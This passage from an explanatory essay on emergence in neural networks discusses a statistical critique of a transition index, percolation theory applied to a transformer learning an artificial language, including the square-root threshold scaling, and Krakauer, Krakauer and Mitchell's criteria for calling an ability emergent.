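The exchange follows from arithmetic and would occur even if the text had no structure. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a 21-word window has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q). The index is therefore 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. When q rises from 5% to 90%, the index for correct words falls from 0.95 to 0.10, and the index for incorrect words rises from 0.05 to 0.90. The index mostly measures the share of correct words, so it adds little independent evidence of a transition. Hong and Hong's second test, the distance from a Poisson distribution, depends on q in much the same way.

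The study shows that a small model can learn to form words over a fairly short part of training. Its control parameter is training time, and it uses only one network size, so its results don't apply directly to abilities that appear in larger models. Repeating it with networks and texts of several sizes could show whether the change takes up a smaller share of training as they grow.

### Percolation

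Percolation theory offers a different kind of transition, in which scattered clusters join into one that spans much of a network. Imagine a large set of points with links between randomly chosen pairs, and let c be the average number of links per point. If S is the share of points in the largest cluster, a point lies outside that cluster only if none of its neighbours is inside, which has probability exp(−cS). Therefore

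S = 1 − exp(−cS)

The equation works like the one for the Curie-Weiss magnetization. The right-hand side starts with slope c, so for c up to 1 the only solution is S = 0, and above 1 a second solution grows continuously from zero. Close to the threshold, S is about 2(c − 1), so β is 1 instead of the magnet's 1/2, and the onset is gentler. At 1% past the threshold, the largest cluster contains 2% of the points, whereas the magnet has 17% of its full magnetization. The number of points, n, is a separate system size, and adding points sharpens the onset. The range of c over which the change is blurred shrinks as n^(−1/3), from about 0.1 for a thousand points to 0.01 for a million.

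Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, apply this idea to a transformer that learns an artificial language. A grammar determines the order of the parts of speech, and type constraints determine which words can go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language has 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties, divided equally into 10 classes. In the training data, each entity occurs with about 15% of the properties of its class. The transformer is trained on new sentences at every step, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data.

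The model learned the rules in order. Its sentences became grammatical after about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never to almost always combining subjects, verbs and objects that belong together. Soon afterwards, it improved at two narrower tasks, putting scrambled sentences back in order and writing sentences from given words. It began to learn which descriptions suit which entities only after roughly 10,000 steps, and then improved gradually. It eventually got 30–35% of these descriptions right. Memorizing the pairs in its training data would have given only 15–20%, so it must have inferred some valid pairs it had never seen.

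In the percolation model, entities form one side of a graph and properties the other, with a link for each pair seen in training. Two entities that share a property probably belong to the same class, so the learner can infer that one may have the other's properties too. Chains of links let it make such inferences about more distantly connected entities. Once a large cluster forms, the learner can in principle infer most of the class's pairs from a small share of them.

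The threshold takes only a few lines to derive. Let there be E entities and K properties, and suppose each pair has a link with probability p. An entity then leads to pK properties on average, and each of those leads to pE entities. A cluster can keep growing only if the product, p²EK, exceeds 1, so

p_c = 1/√(EK)

and the number of links at the threshold is √(EK). For one class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 402 links out of 162,000 possible pairs. For all ten classes together, it is about 4,000.

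With the number of entities fixed, the amount of data needed should therefore grow as the square root of the number of descriptive properties, K. To test this, Lubana and colleagues increased K and checked which power of K aligned the onsets when they divided the amount of data by it.

| Increase in the number of properties | Predicted delay, √K | Delay if each property needed a fixed number of examples, K | Delay found for unscrambling, K^1.5 |
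| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |

The square-root rule fit both the share of descriptions that suited their entities and the probability the model gave to suitable ones. This is good evidence for the theory because the simplest alternatives give other powers of K. If the model had to see each property a fixed number of times, the delay would be proportional to K, and if it had to see each entity a fixed number of times, there would be no delay. As the theory predicts, adding descriptive properties did not delay the earlier stages, in which the model learned the grammar and the rules for combining subjects, verbs and objects.

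The ability to unscramble descriptive sentences, however, was delayed in proportion to K^1.5. Lubana and colleagues do not explain this, except to suggest that the model must also learn how to unscramble. This task is the experiment's closest equivalent to a benchmark ability. A forecaster who applied the square-root rule to it would have expected ten times as many properties to make the delay three times as long, instead of about thirty times.

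The theory also predicts shifts in the onset better than it predicts the onset's position. Even if each training step supplied only one new pair, the graph would reach its threshold of about 4,000 links well before step 10,000. The transformer probably needs to see a pair many times before that pair counts as a link, and the theory does not specify how many. Varying the number of entities would also be a useful test, because E and K enter the formula in the same way. A finite-size test would increase both E and K and check whether the onset sharpens.

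Percolation gives a rule for how the threshold shifts, which universality does not. Lubana and colleagues can use this rule because they built the language and know how many entities, properties and classes it has. Nobody has these counts for English or for computer programming. The result also applies to longer training rather than to larger models, because the control parameter is the amount of data and the network's size is held fixed.

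### A standard that doesn't depend on abruptness

Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent if performance improves discontinuously, several tasks improve together, and the model learns some general regularity of the data at that point. Their percolation model satisfies the first condition only loosely, because its transition is continuous.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* drops the requirement that emergence be abrupt. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell want evidence that a network has formed a simpler internal description, a small set of variables that predicts its behaviour without tracking individual weights. Their model is fluid mechanics, which predicts a flow from quantities such as pressure and total mass and ignores the separate molecules. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold: a new organization that arises with scale, a critical change, compression,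 new basic elements for encoding the data, and generalization to different tasks. A sudden gain in performance isn't enough, because a computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds its final loop, and nobody would call that emergent.

Lubana and colleagues' transformer is a promising candidate under this standard. A full table of which entity goes with which property would have 16.2 million entries, but 18,900 class labels, one for each entity and property, are enough to determine which pairs are valid. The transformer's correct guesses about unseen pairs suggest that it uses something like these labels. But this evidence comes from the network's output, and Krakauer and colleagues require evidence from inside it. Researchers would have to find where the network represents the classes and show that changing this representation changes its answers.

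They find the most persuasive case so far in unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on image networks. As those networks grow, their error on new images falls, rises and falls again. At the peak, the statistics of the weights change from an exponential form to a power law, which suggests that the network has reorganized how it represents images. This links an internal change to network size, which none of the language-model studies above does convincingly. But network size is both the control parameter and the system size, so a finite-size test would also have to vary the amount or complexity of the images.
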